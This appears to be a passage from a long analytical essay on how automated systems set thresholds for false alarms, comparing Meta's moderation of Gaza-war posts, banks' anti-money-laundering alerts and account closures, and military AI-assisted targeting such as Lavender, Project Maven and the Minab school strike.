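The Oversight Board took up two wartime cases in December 2023 and decided them in 12 days, using a fast procedure for the first time. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta.

The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* concerns an Instagram video posted in the second week of November. It showed dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near Gaza's Al-Shifa hospital, with a caption blaming the Israeli army. Meta's software removed it under a rule against showing internal organs. The user appealed, and the software rejected the appeal because the classifier indicated "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rule. No person had looked at the video. After the Board picked the case, Meta said it couldn't tell whether the video showed organs. Meta also said that even if it did, the video should have stayed up behind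 a warning screen, because the user had posted it to raise awareness.

The Board said that the lowered threshold may have made matters worse. But if the score was as high as the rejection of the appeal implied, the video might have come down at the old threshold too. The appeal is the more serious problem, because checking a classifier's decision against the same classifier's score adds no information, and the harm from a false alarm depends on how quickly somebody can correct it.

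The Board accepted that a crisis can justify temporary limits on speech. It objected to applying them to graphic posts that document possible war crimes, at a time when few journalists could get into Gaza and residents' videos were an important source of news. Under the cost rule, F had risen during the war as well as M, so the figure of a twelfth understates how far M would have had to rise to justify the change. The Board also objected to Meta barring the restored video from recommendations. According to its decision, Meta had still not returned the thresholds to their earlier levels by 11 December.

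The second case, *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*, concerned a Facebook video of a woman begging Hamas gunmen for her life. Meta's software removed it because it matched a video Meta had stored for automatic removal, under a rule against showing victims at the moment of a terrorist attack. The lower thresholds were not involved. The Board agreed with removing such videos at first, to protect the hostages' dignity, but the hostages' families soon began sharing them to campaign for the hostages' release. Meta made an exception on about 20 October for accounts on a list that guarantees extra human review, and extended it to everyone else only on 16 November. The Board found this too slow. The delay harmed Israelis, who were also foreign users of an American platform, so Palestinians were not the only users for whom Meta was slow to correct false alarms.

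Meta accepted both rulings. In its public reply to one, *Hostages Kidnapped from Israel* (2023), the company said it would take no further action because it had already restored the video and the Board had made no formal recommendations.

### Human Rights Watch's thousand cases

Two videos can't show how common such errors were. Human Rights Watch gathered a larger sample for *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023). It publicly asked, in English, Arabic and Hebrew, for evidence of any kind of censorship of any viewpoint on the conflict, and reviewed the 1,285 reports it had received by 28 November. Researchers checked screenshots and context, and excluded cases with too little evidence and posts that might count as incitement. That left 1,050 cases in which Meta had removed or suppressed peaceful speech, 1,049 of them supporting Palestinians and one supporting Israel.

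The lopsided count is weak evidence of bias. People chose whether to report, those who follow a human rights group may not be typical, and the organisation says its cases may not reflect the overall pattern. It examined only false alarms, not harmful posts that Meta left up. Nobody can calculate an error rate from the 1,050 errors without knowing how many posts the software classified correctly.

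The cases are also limited evidence about the lowered thresholds, because they came from more than 60 countries and were mostly in English, while Meta lowered the thresholds only for content from the region. Meta most often cited its spam rule and seldom cited its rules on hate speech, bullying and incitement. The report does establish that Meta made many errors and that people often had no way to correct them. In over 300 cases, users showed that they could not appeal because the button was missing or did nothing.

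Meta (2024) partly conceded the point about thresholds in its human rights report for 2023, writing that lowering them "can inadvertently limit discussion of critical world events" and that it therefore tries to keep such measures temporary and proportionate. It had also stopped adding penalties to users' accounts for some of the removals, and loosened spam limits that were blocking people who posted a lot. These steps made false alarms less harmful, which suggests that Meta gave some weight to that harm.

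It is harder to establish how temporary the measures were. In spring 2024 Meta told a coalition of digital rights groups that it had lifted "most" of them. The coalition replied in 7amleh's *Civil Society Statement in Response to Meta's Letter* (2024) that it had seen no clear evidence of this. Warren's office had asked for the number of posts removed in each language and the share reinstated on appeal. Meta answered that it had removed or marked as disturbing more than 2.2 million pieces of content in Hebrew and Arabic in the first nine days, without separating the two languages.

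### What Meta has fixed since

BSR's 2022 audit made 21 recommendations. In its final update on them, Meta (2025) reports that it has completed 16, including four that it now classifies as existing practice. The most relevant to false alarms is a system, launched in November 2024, that identifies the dialect of an Arabic post and routes the post to a reviewer likely to understand it. Meta expects this to reduce errors but gives no measurements. The system should help with posts that reach a human reviewer, but the Al-Shifa video never reached one.

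Meta dropped two other recommendations, citing priorities and resources. One was to tell penalised users more precisely how a post broke the rules, which would have helped them appeal. The other was to track how much hate speech targets particular groups, such as Jews or Muslims. Without that figure, Meta can't know how many attacks on each group its software misses, so it has little basis for deciding how many false alarms to accept to stop them. The update does not discuss the October 2023 thresholds.

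### Higher confidence in 2025

In January 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that Meta would require much higher confidence before its software removed a post. For less serious violations, Meta would stop searching automatically and rely on user reports. Kaplan wrote that Meta had removed millions of posts a day in December 2024, and that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. Even at two million removals a day, that would be 200,000 to 400,000 mistakes daily. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, acknowledged that the software would now miss more harmful content.

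Meta thought an error rate of 10 to 20% was too high in ordinary times, although in 2023 it had accepted a threshold at which three in four hidden comments would be harmless. The comparison is rough because the first figure is an average over all removals, the second applies only to comments that barely reached the threshold, and Meta made the 2023 decision during a war. Kaplan's announcement did not limit the higher confidence requirement to Americans, so it should apply to hostile comments from Gaza as much as to those from Texas.

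But Meta said it would keep searching automatically for the most serious violations, listing terrorism first. That leaves in place much of what critics of Meta's Arabic moderation had complained about. Meta bans praise and support for groups it designates as dangerous, including Hamas, which governed Gaza and ran its ministries. BSR had found that this policy was more likely to affect Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users, partly because of errors. Human Rights Watch described how Instagram removed a Turkish broadcaster's report that Israel had ordered a children's hospital to evacuate, presumably because it quoted Gaza's health ministry.

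Meta later reported that its enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. The October 2023 cuts had not applied there.

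## Banks: suspicion alerts and lost remittances

Meta can raise its thresholds when it chooses. Banks have less freedom when they look for money laundering, the movement of criminal proceeds to make them appear legitimate. Regulators fine banks for failing to report laundering, but not for reporting innocent customers. Banks screen for terrorist funding in much the same way. The customers they drop include firms that send migrants' wages home, so a false alarm at a bank in London can delay money meant for a family in Mogadishu.

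### From alert to report

Large banks use software that checks payments against fixed rules or a statistical model and raises an alert when a pattern looks suspicious. For example, a run of cash deposits just under $10,000 can trigger an alert, because US banks must report any cash transaction above that amount. An analyst reviews the alert and either dismisses it or opens an investigation. If the bank is still suspicious after investigating, it sends a suspicious activity report to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) in the US or the National Crime Agency in Britain. The reports are confidential, so a customer can't challenge one and may never learn of it.

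GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, studied 11 banks and followed one community bank's alerts through 2018. The bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts, investigated 60 and filed nine reports, or roughly one for every 780 alerts. Other banks may do better. *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (2026) cites another source's average of 95% false alerts. Both figures depend on the judgement of banks, which may dismiss alerts about real launderers or report innocent customers, so neither is a true error rate.

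Britain has national totals, but they count only cases that staff or a system have already referred to the officer who decides whether to report them. Banks and building societies made 1.68 million of these internal referrals in 2024/25 and passed 620,872 to the National Crime Agency, according to the financial regulator, the FCA. That is 37%, down from 51% five years earlier. Over that time, referrals grew by 82% and reports to the agency by only 32%, so banks were rejecting many more of their own referrals.

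In the same year these banks ended 473,556 customer relationships for financial-crime reasons and refused 1.08 million more. Financial crime includes fraud, and the totals don't show how many of these people had done anything wrong. The banks also received 4,350 new restraint orders, which courts use to freeze suspected criminal assets, or about one for every 109 customers they dropped. A court needs much more evidence than a bank does, so the other 108 were not all innocent, but hardly any of them can have had a judge review their case.

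### The crying-wolf model

If reporting a transaction costs a bank little and failing to report one can cost it millions, the bank has reason to report almost anything. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, Előd Takáts (2006) worked out when this over-reporting makes the reports useless.

The model covers a single transfer, which may or may not be laundering. The bank can pay to monitor the transfer, which gives it a high or low signal that is right more often than not but never certain. It then decides whether to file a report, which takes staff time. A short form can't convey everything the bank knows, so the government learns only whether the bank reported the transfer. The government then chooses how hard to investigate, and more effort gives it a better chance of finding the truth. It fines the bank if it proves laundering that the bank did not report, but it does not penalize mistaken reports.

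Ideally the bank would monitor every transfer and report only the high signals. The fine has to meet two conditions for that. It must be large enough that monitoring pays:

fine ≥ (r × c + w) / (s × i)

Here c is the cost of a report, w the cost of monitoring a transfer, r the share of transfers that give a high signal, and s the share that give a high signal and really are laundering. The chance that the government uncovers laundering the bank did not report is i. The fine must also be small enough that the bank stays silent about low signals:

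fine ≤ c / (q × i)

where q is the chance that a transfer with a low signal is laundering after all. Above this limit the bank protects itself by reporting everything.

Suppose 1 transfer in 100 is laundering, the signal is right 90% of the time, a report costs £100 and monitoring costs £5. Suppose the government also uncovers the truth about half of the transfers that banks report. Under the model's formulas, the right fine is then anywhere between about £261,000 and £13.3 million, and the government prosecutes 45% of all laundering. With a fine above £13.3 million, banks report every transfer, so the government can't tell which ones deserve attention and prosecutes only 6%. It would prosecute the same share with no fine and no reports, without the paperwork for everyone involved.

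The two conditions conflict when reporting is too cheap compared with monitoring, because any fine large enough to make the bank monitor also makes it report everything. In the example, this happens once a report costs less than about 63p. Takáts warned that technology would probably lower reporting costs, a concern now that software can draft text for almost nothing.

His first remedy is to lower fines, or to promise banks with a good record a period without fines. In the model, the fine should fall as the crime becomes more harmful, contrary to the usual view that worse crimes call for heavier penalties. This is because the government investigates harmful crimes harder, which makes an omission riskier for the bank. His second remedy is a fee for each report. Every report makes the others less informative, and the fee charges the bank for that externality. The government could return the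 money to the industry as a whole without weakening the incentive.

In this model, a false alarm is harmful only because it wastes effort and dilutes other reports. The fee would have to be higher if it also covered the harm to customers whom banks wrongly report.

### Does more reporting make reports useless?

Takáts's evidence comes from the United States between 1996 and 2004. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year before 2001 and by about 45,000 a year afterwards. Yet money-laundering prosecutions declined after peaking in 1999, while estimates of the amount laundered stayed roughly level. In 2005 FinCEN worried that banks had come to see filing more reports, whether or not they suspected anything, as "the key to avoiding regulatory and criminal scrutiny".

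These trends are consistent with the model, which is all Takáts claims. But prosecutions depend on many things besides the quality of reports, and federal investigators had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001. A better test would compare banks under more and less pressure at the same time. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) did this in Italy, using confidential data on inspections. Banks filed more reports after an inspection, especially if the authorities followed it up, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is evidence against crying wolf in Italy, but it doesn't contradict the model, in which moderate pressure improves reporting and only excessive pressure ruins it.

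American investigators also say they find the reports useful. In a GAO survey of six federal agencies, an estimated 72% of staff who conducted investigations had used reports that banks file under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US anti-laundering law. The ABA Banking Journal's *Bank Secrecy Act filings used in most IRS-CI financial crime investigations* (2026) says that suspicious activity reports mentioned the main subject in nearly 80% of investigations by the tax authority's criminal investigators. Neither figure measures the share of reports that helped an investigation, so both could be high even if most reports led nowhere.

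A stronger objection is to Takáts's assumption that the government learns nothing from a report except that it exists. The FBI told GAO that it runs every report through its own software, which can compare names, addresses and accounts across millions of filings. A weak report may become useful years later, when its subject turns up in another case. This software therefore reduces the damage extra reports do to law enforcement, but it doesn't help an innocent customer, whose name is now in a police database under a suspicion the customer can't see.

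### Closing an account at one chance in 5,000

A bank that files a report can keep the customer, but closing the account is often cheaper. Suppose an account earns the bank £2,000, and an undetected launderer would cost it £10 million. By the cost rule, closing the account pays once the probability of laundering exceeds 2,000/(2,000 + 10,000,000), or about 1 in 5,000. Among accounts at that threshold, the bank closes 5,000 innocent customers' accounts for each launderer's.

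Suppose that losing the account costs an innocent customer £20,000 in missed payments and lost business. If the bank had to count that loss too, it would close the account only when the probability of laundering was above about 1 in 455. The £10 million is the bank's own cost, which may be more or less than the harm the laundering does to society.

The threshold for closing an account depends heavily on its profit. An account that earns the bank £200 is worth closing at a 1 in 50,000 chance that the customer is dishonest. If regulators expect checks that cost £3,000 a year on an account that brings in £2,000, the bank is better off closing it even when it is sure the customer is honest.

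Banks have several reasons to close the accounts of firms that transfer migrants' money. These firms earn a bank little, send money to countries it considers risky, and combine many people's payments before depositing them, so the bank can't see the individual senders. But closing one firm's account affects all of those senders and everyone who depends on them.

### Barclays and Dahabshiil

In December 2012 US regulators penalised the British bank HSBC for weak controls, after it had let at least $881 million of drug money through. The penalties included $500 million from one agency and $165 million from another. Five months later Barclays told Dahabshiil, one of the largest firms sending money to Somalia, that it would close the firm's account. Dahabshiil was one of 250 such firms that Barclays wanted to drop, according to IBTimes UK's *Dahabshiil Wins Injunction Against Barclays Bank to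 Keep Money Flowing to Somalia*.

Barclays said publicly that these firms might involve it in money laundering or terrorist funding without its knowledge, and pointed to "global banks receiving fines of hundreds of millions". FinTech Futures' *Barclays loses High Court battle on remittance closures* reports that Dahabshiil had been a Barclays customer for 15 years and argued that its own controls were robust. Remittances brought Somalia about $1.2 billion a year, around a third of its national income. City AM's *Somali transfer firm wins right to keep banking with Barclays* reports that Dahabshiil had some 100,000 customers in Britain and that the United Nations and the runner Mo Farah supported its campaign.

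On 5 November 2013 the High Court ordered Barclays to keep Dahabshiil's account open until a full trial. Dahabshiil had argued that Barclays was abusing a dominant market position, as Brick Court Chambers' *International money remitter wins interim injunction against Barclays* (2013) explains. The judge compared what each side stood to lose. According to Bristows' *High Court grants injunctions against Barclays in a non-FRAND competition case*, Dahabshiil and a fellow claimant had found no comparable bank, while Barclays was unlikely to lose any money by waiting. The court therefore weighed a false-alarm cost that Barclays had been free to ignore. It could do so because Dahabshiil was large enough to sue and happened to have a claim under competition law, advantages that a mother in Mogadishu did not have.

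Later claimants can't count on the same result. Mondaq's *High Court dismisses injunction application to prevent current account closure* describes another case, in which the bank had filed a suspicious activity report about its customer and could not reveal this until shortly before the court decided. The customer lost. The article concludes that English courts will be slow to stop a closure when the bank has real financial-crime concerns.

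### Low profits or fear of regulators

American banks closed remittance firms' accounts too. GAO's report *Bank Secrecy Act* covers these closures from 2014 to 2016, based on a survey of banks. Of 91 banks with such customers, 40 had closed at least one account because of money-laundering risk. Eighteen banks reported closing a total of 1,098 accounts in 2016, including 601 at one very large bank. Too few banks responded for GAO to generalize these results to the whole country.

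Banks could give more than one reason for closing an account. Thirty of the 40 cited suspicious activity reports on the account, and 28 said the customer had not supplied information. Nineteen said this type of customer drew more attention from regulators, and only 12 said compliance costs had made such customers unprofitable. One bank examiner told GAO that banks generally close an account automatically after a set number of reports. Defensive reporting therefore does direct harm, because a bank may file a weak report when it loses nothing by being wrong, then later use that report as grounds for closing the account.

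Banks reply that these accounts don't earn enough, and the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Department Announces 2023 De-Risking Strategy* (2023) calls profitability the primary factor in such closures. But Davis Polk's *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy* notes that the Treasury counts the cost of anti-laundering checks under profitability. According to Vixio's *High AML/CFT compliance costs and risks are most important causes of de-risking*, the strategy says this cost "often outweighs the revenue generated by these accounts".

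Low profit and fear of regulators are partly the same explanation. Banks run expensive checks because regulators may punish them for doing too little, and the expense makes the account unprofitable. One bank told GAO that examiners rated it high-risk when it went from one money-services customer to two, but examiners said they never tell banks to close accounts. The accounts are also small, and some banks would have dropped them even without regulators. Money Laundering News' *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation* (2023) criticised the strategy for doing little to separate these causes. In 2015, the World Bank had recommended that regulators help banks tell riskier remittance firms from safer ones, and clarify how much a bank must know about its customers' own customers.

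Remittance firms' loss of bank accounts is fairly well documented. For a separate study, GAO interviewed 12 firms serving Haiti, Liberia, Nepal and particularly Somalia, and all 12 had lost some banking relationships within ten years. Inter-American Dialogue, a Washington research group, found that US banks closed the accounts of Somali-American firms at nearly twice the rate of Latin American ones, though the gap could reflect real differences in risk as well as prejudice.

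The effect of these closures on families is mostly inferred. The Dialogue feared that closures could shut down formal remittances to Somalia entirely, but GAO found that money kept reaching the countries it studied. Nine of the 12 firms had turned to channels outside the banks, such as cash couriers. Couriers presumably cost more and take longer, so families may pay higher fees and receive money later, but a count of closed accounts doesn't measure either effect. GAO's *Banking at the border money laundering and derisking* (2018) notes that transfers outside banks are harder for authorities to monitor for crime, so closing an account to avoid missing a crime may make later misses more likely.

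### Machine learning and the missing launderers

Many researchers hope that machine learning will cut false alerts without letting more launderers through. A review, *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), cites a test at the Norwegian bank DNB in which a model halved manual reviews and still detected 80% of suspicious cases. That would spare many innocent customers a review. But a bank that pays heavily for misses may not accept missing one suspicious case in five to save analysts' time.

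*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) reports a more extreme version of this trade-off. It tested several models on a public dataset of artificial transactions, of which 0.1% were laundering. At the chosen threshold, the best model raised 72 alerts, and 64 were correct, a precision of 89%. The alert rate was 0.51 per 10,000 transactions, which implies about 1.4 million transactions and 1,400 cases of laundering, so the model caught fewer than 5% of the cases. Its average precision across all thresholds was 0.047, compared with 1 for a perfect model. To catch most of the laundering, a bank would have to lower the threshold until nearly every alert was false.

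Results might be better or worse on real payments. Banks keep customer data confidential. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) notes that this makes methods hard to compare and pushes researchers towards artificial data.

*Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026) describes the typical training data as past transactions labeled by whether each was potentially suspicious. These labels record what the bank suspected rather than what the customer did, so if staff reported weak cases to avoid fines, a model trained on the bank's records learns to flag weak cases. The paper looks for unfair differences in how often a model flags different groups, and separates out the part that a bank can attribute to legitimate signs of risk. The result depends heavily on which signs the bank accepts as legitimate. If sending money to Somalia is one of them,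 a model could flag most Somali customers and still pass the test.

### Fewer penalties for banks

US regulators are considering something close to Takáts's first remedy. In April 2026 FinCEN (2026) proposed to judge banks by how well they combat illicit finance instead of by "mere technical compliance". Once a bank had properly set up its anti-laundering programme, regulators could take certain actions against it only for the most serious failures in running it, and would have to consult FinCEN first. The proposal also gives banks an incentive to adopt better technology. According to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*, a bank could cite its effective use of artificial intelligence as evidence that its programme works.

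The rule would take effect a year after FinCEN adopts a final version. It was still a proposal in late October, when *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) described a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or just weaker.

Either way, lighter penalties change only the bank's cost of missing a launderer. If that expected cost fell from £10 million to £1 million, the bank in the earlier example would close accounts above a 1 in 500 chance of laundering instead of 1 in 5,000. Many honest customers would keep their accounts, but at the new threshold the bank would still close about 500 honest accounts for every launderer's, because each wrongful closure would still cost it only £2,000.

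## Armies: AI-selected targets and foreign civilians

A bank that wrongly closes an account loses that customer's business, but an army that kills the wrong person abroad may lose little more than the missile. If the army overlooks a fighter, he may go on to kill its soldiers. Armies now use software to help find targets, and journalists and monitoring groups have described the results in Gaza, Somalia and Iran. Most of the evidence comes from leaks and outside counts, because the armies keep their thresholds and error rates secret.

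### How sure, and how many bystanders

An army accepts two separate risks when it bombs a target. The first is that analysts may have mistaken a civilian for a fighter or a school for a barracks. This is a false positive, like a wrong face match, and the army's tolerance for it is how sure it must be before it strikes. The second is that the strike may kill people near the target. They can die even when the identification is right, so a better classifier would not necessarily save them. The army's tolerance for this risk is the number of bystander deaths it will accept per target.

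Extending the cost rule to cover both risks takes one more symbol. Let n be the expected number of bystander deaths, and let F be the cost of one civilian death. A strike has an expected cost of (1 − p)F for the chance that the target is innocent, plus nF for the bystanders. Holding back has an expected cost of pM, where M is the harm a real fighter would go on to do. An army that counts a share k of civilian harm therefore strikes when:

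p > (1 + n)kF / (kF + M)

Suppose an army will accept up to 20 bystander deaths to kill a fighter it has identified with certainty. M is then 20 times kF, and this ratio determines how sure the army should be in every other case.

| Expected bystander deaths | Certainty needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 5 | 29% |
| 10 | 52% |
| 15 | 76% |
| 20 | 100% |

The more bystanders there are, the surer the army needs to be, and a single level of certainty for all strikes does not account for this. In the first row, an army following the formula would shoot a person standing alone who had a one-in-twenty chance of being a fighter and was therefore almost certainly a civilian. The law of war does not allow that trade and limits each risk separately.

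### The law and the American standards

The main text is the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Under its duty of precaution, an attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, choose weapons and timing that spare civilians as far as possible, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must presume that they are. Even when the target is military, the duty of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage the attacker expects. Neither Israel nor the United States has joined the Protocol, but both accept the basic duties of precaution and proportionality as customary law.

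The Protocol sets no numerical limits, so armies decide for themselves how much doubt is too much and how many deaths are excessive. In 2013 the Obama administration required "near certainty" for strikes outside active war zones, both that the target was present and that no civilian would be killed or injured. In ordinary combat, US rules have required only "reasonable certainty" that a target is a legitimate military one, and have judged harm to bystanders by the proportionality test.

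Neither "near certainty" nor "reasonable certainty" has an official percentage, and a small change in wording can hide a large change in how an army weighs wrongful killings against missed targets. If near certainty meant 95%, an army would be treating the killing of a misidentified person as 19 times as bad as letting a real target go. If reasonable certainty meant 80%, it would be treating it as 4 times as bad. The right ratio also depends on how much danger soldiers should accept to spare foreign civilians, which is itself a moral dispute.

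### Lavender in Gaza

The most detailed account of an army scoring people as targets is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call into Israel's campaign in Gaza after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. It described software that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, the system had marked about 37,000 people. The number depended on where officers set the threshold, and when they defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the software also picked out police and civil defence workers.

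The army approved wide use of the list after intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names and judged about 90% correct. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) described the other 10% as the system's targeting error rate. If that rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people were marked by mistake. In a population of about 2.2 million, that is a false-positive rate of less than 0.2%, which would make the system sound very accurate.

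In a passage that Longreads (2024) reproduced, one officer said that the staff who reviewed targets often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each one before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The check could catch a woman whom the software had marked in error, but not a male teacher or policeman. The British operators who compare faces at least look for the mistake the software might have made.

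The second tolerance, for civilian deaths, was also high. In the first weeks of the war, the army reportedly accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative, which Fortune (2024) called unprecedented. For senior commanders, Abraham's sources said, it sometimes accepted more than 100. The army often struck these men at home. A separate system called "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a marked man returned home, often to his family, according to The Conversation.

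Striking targets at home makes both kinds of error worse. Suppose 100 such strikes kill an average of two bystanders each, far below the reported ceiling. With 90% precision, they kill 10 men who were not militants and 200 bystanders, 20 of them beside a misidentified man. Perfect identification would prevent only 30 of those 210 deaths, so the bystander limit matters much more than the software's accuracy.

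The reported limit also gives some evidence about k. An army that gave foreign civilians full weight would accept 15 deaths per junior militant only if each militant threatened about 15 lives. For 30,000 junior militants, that would be 450,000 lives, which is hard to believe. Either the army gave these civilians much less than full weight, or it valued the strikes for reasons other than saving lives, such as destroying Hamas as an organisation. Most strikes may have had fewer expected deaths than the limit allowed, but the army would still have had to think a strike at the limit worthwhile.

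This account rests on six unnamed intelligence officers, and nobody has published records that would confirm their figures. The Israeli military disputes it. In a statement in IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, the military said that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" and that its information systems help analysts. According to an entry in the AI Incident Database, it also rejected the claim that it had any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The military had earlier acknowledged using automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". The denial and the officers' account conflict less than they seem to, because the rules could require independent checks while officers spent only 20 seconds on each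 one.

### What an average of 90% leaves out

The 90% figure is an average over everyone on the list. To choose a threshold, an army needs to know the precision among people who barely made the list, since they are the ones it would spare by raising the threshold slightly.

Suppose 30,000 of the 37,000 had high scores, and 97% of them were militants. The other 7,000 scored just above the threshold, and only 60% of them were militants. The average is exactly 90%, but the lower group contains 2,800 of the 3,700 mistakes. By dropping that group, the army would spare 2,800 innocent people and lose 4,200 militants. That is one and a half militants for each innocent person spared, far fewer than the nine that the average suggests. At the bottom of the list, most of the people might be innocent.

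The 90% figure also applies only to the threshold in use when staff drew the sample. If officers later lowered the threshold to find more targets, the extra names would have been less reliable than those in the sample, and the figure would no longer hold. The figure could also be no more reliable than the judgement of the staff who checked the sample. They checked for affiliation with Hamas, which also employed police officers and civil servants whom the law of war generally protects.

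### Project Maven in Somalia

In December 2017, the United States began using AI to find targets through Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that trained software to detect people and vehicles in drone footage. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after protests, and the software company Palantir took its place. Palantir's Maven Smart System now combines drone, radar, satellite and text data on one screen to speed up targeting.

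Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), written for the civilian casualty tracking group Airwars, examines Maven's first years in Somalia, where US forces were fighting the Islamist insurgent group al-Shabaab. The figures appear in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarizes the version The Intercept published. They cover strikes that local sources and others attribute to US forces, and the death counts are minimums.

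| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If each strike had remained as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 extra deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. That higher toll is also uncertain. The last row amounts to roughly 9 of 64 strikes and 31 of 153, and a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

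The rules for strikes changed in the same period. In March 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where commanders no longer needed near certainty about the target or the safety of civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could increase both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike, even without the software. Some of the strikes in the "before" column took place after the March designation, so they were already under the looser rules.

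To isolate Maven's effect, a researcher would need to compare strikes made with and without it under the same rules. The Pentagon keeps that information classified, and Shabibi concludes that establishing AI's role from a large enough sample is close to impossible.

Remarks by people who know the programme reveal more about how much weight Somalis were given. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told the journalist Katrina Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's more prominent wars. Manson wrote that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high" there. In unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, the first Maven models had a detection accuracy below 30%, and sometimes below 10%, although Manson does not give those figures for Somalia. It makes sense for a developer to try out an immature system where mistakes would cause the least trouble, but here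 that seems to mean the least trouble for the United States, which is what a low counted share would look like in practice.

Official casualty counts made mistakes easy to overlook. In February 2020 the US command for Africa acknowledged two civilian casualties in more than a decade of operations in Somalia. The Intercept (2020) reported that Airwars put the possible number of deaths up to 6,800% higher. The command has since stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm. DeCamp (2026), in *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia*, counted 106 acknowledged US strikes in the country by 3 December, compared with an average of about 77 a year in the two years after Maven arrived.

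A strike in Syria shows how the software can work correctly and still contribute to a false alarm. During the 2019 raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi (2026) recounts in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that a survivor named Barakat said the men inside were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. Two of them died, and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected the claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle but people misjudged who was in it, so the strike would not count as an error in a measure of detection accuracy.

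### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab during lessons. There is still no final count of the dead. On 6 March, UN experts cited reports that at least 165 schoolgirls had been killed (YubaNet, 2026). Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, and *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) put the toll at 175 or more. Later counts are lower. According to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026), the Minab prosecutor counted 156 dead and a UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children.

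The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, but the head of US Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, testified in May that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, but Bloomberg described its contents from interviews with people involved, and EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises that account. Military records still listed the school as a facility of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's elite military force. Maven then recommended the site as a target for the first day, and some staff trusted its recommendations too much.

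The records were badly out of date. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, but by about 2017 walls and separate entrances had cut it off from the base, and a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and playground markings. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a newsletter hostile to the administration, adds details from Bloomberg. One analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system with no link to the main intelligence database. The Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90%, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes.

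A higher threshold would probably not have saved the school. No published account mentions a score, but a system that treated the database as accurate would have wrongly given the target a high one. The error was in the information behind any such score, so precaution would have required checking that information.

The time such checks take can be weighed against the lives they might save. Suppose analysts had spent two more hours on each of 1,000 targets, with an even chance of recognising a school. The work would have taken 2,000 hours and saved an expected 78 people in Minab alone, or one life for about every 25 hours. An army has good reason to hurry on the first day of a war when enemy missile launchers are about to fire, because delay is deadly. But analysts could have spent two hours checking a building that had stood in the same place for years at any time before the war.

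### The UN finding and the dispute over AI

The UN mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed war crimes in Minab and in a second strike, on a sports complex and residential area in Lamerd. According to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which ruled out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the nearby compound. In terms of the two tolerances, the children were harmed because the attacker aimed at the school, not because it accepted harm to bystanders in order to hit a base.

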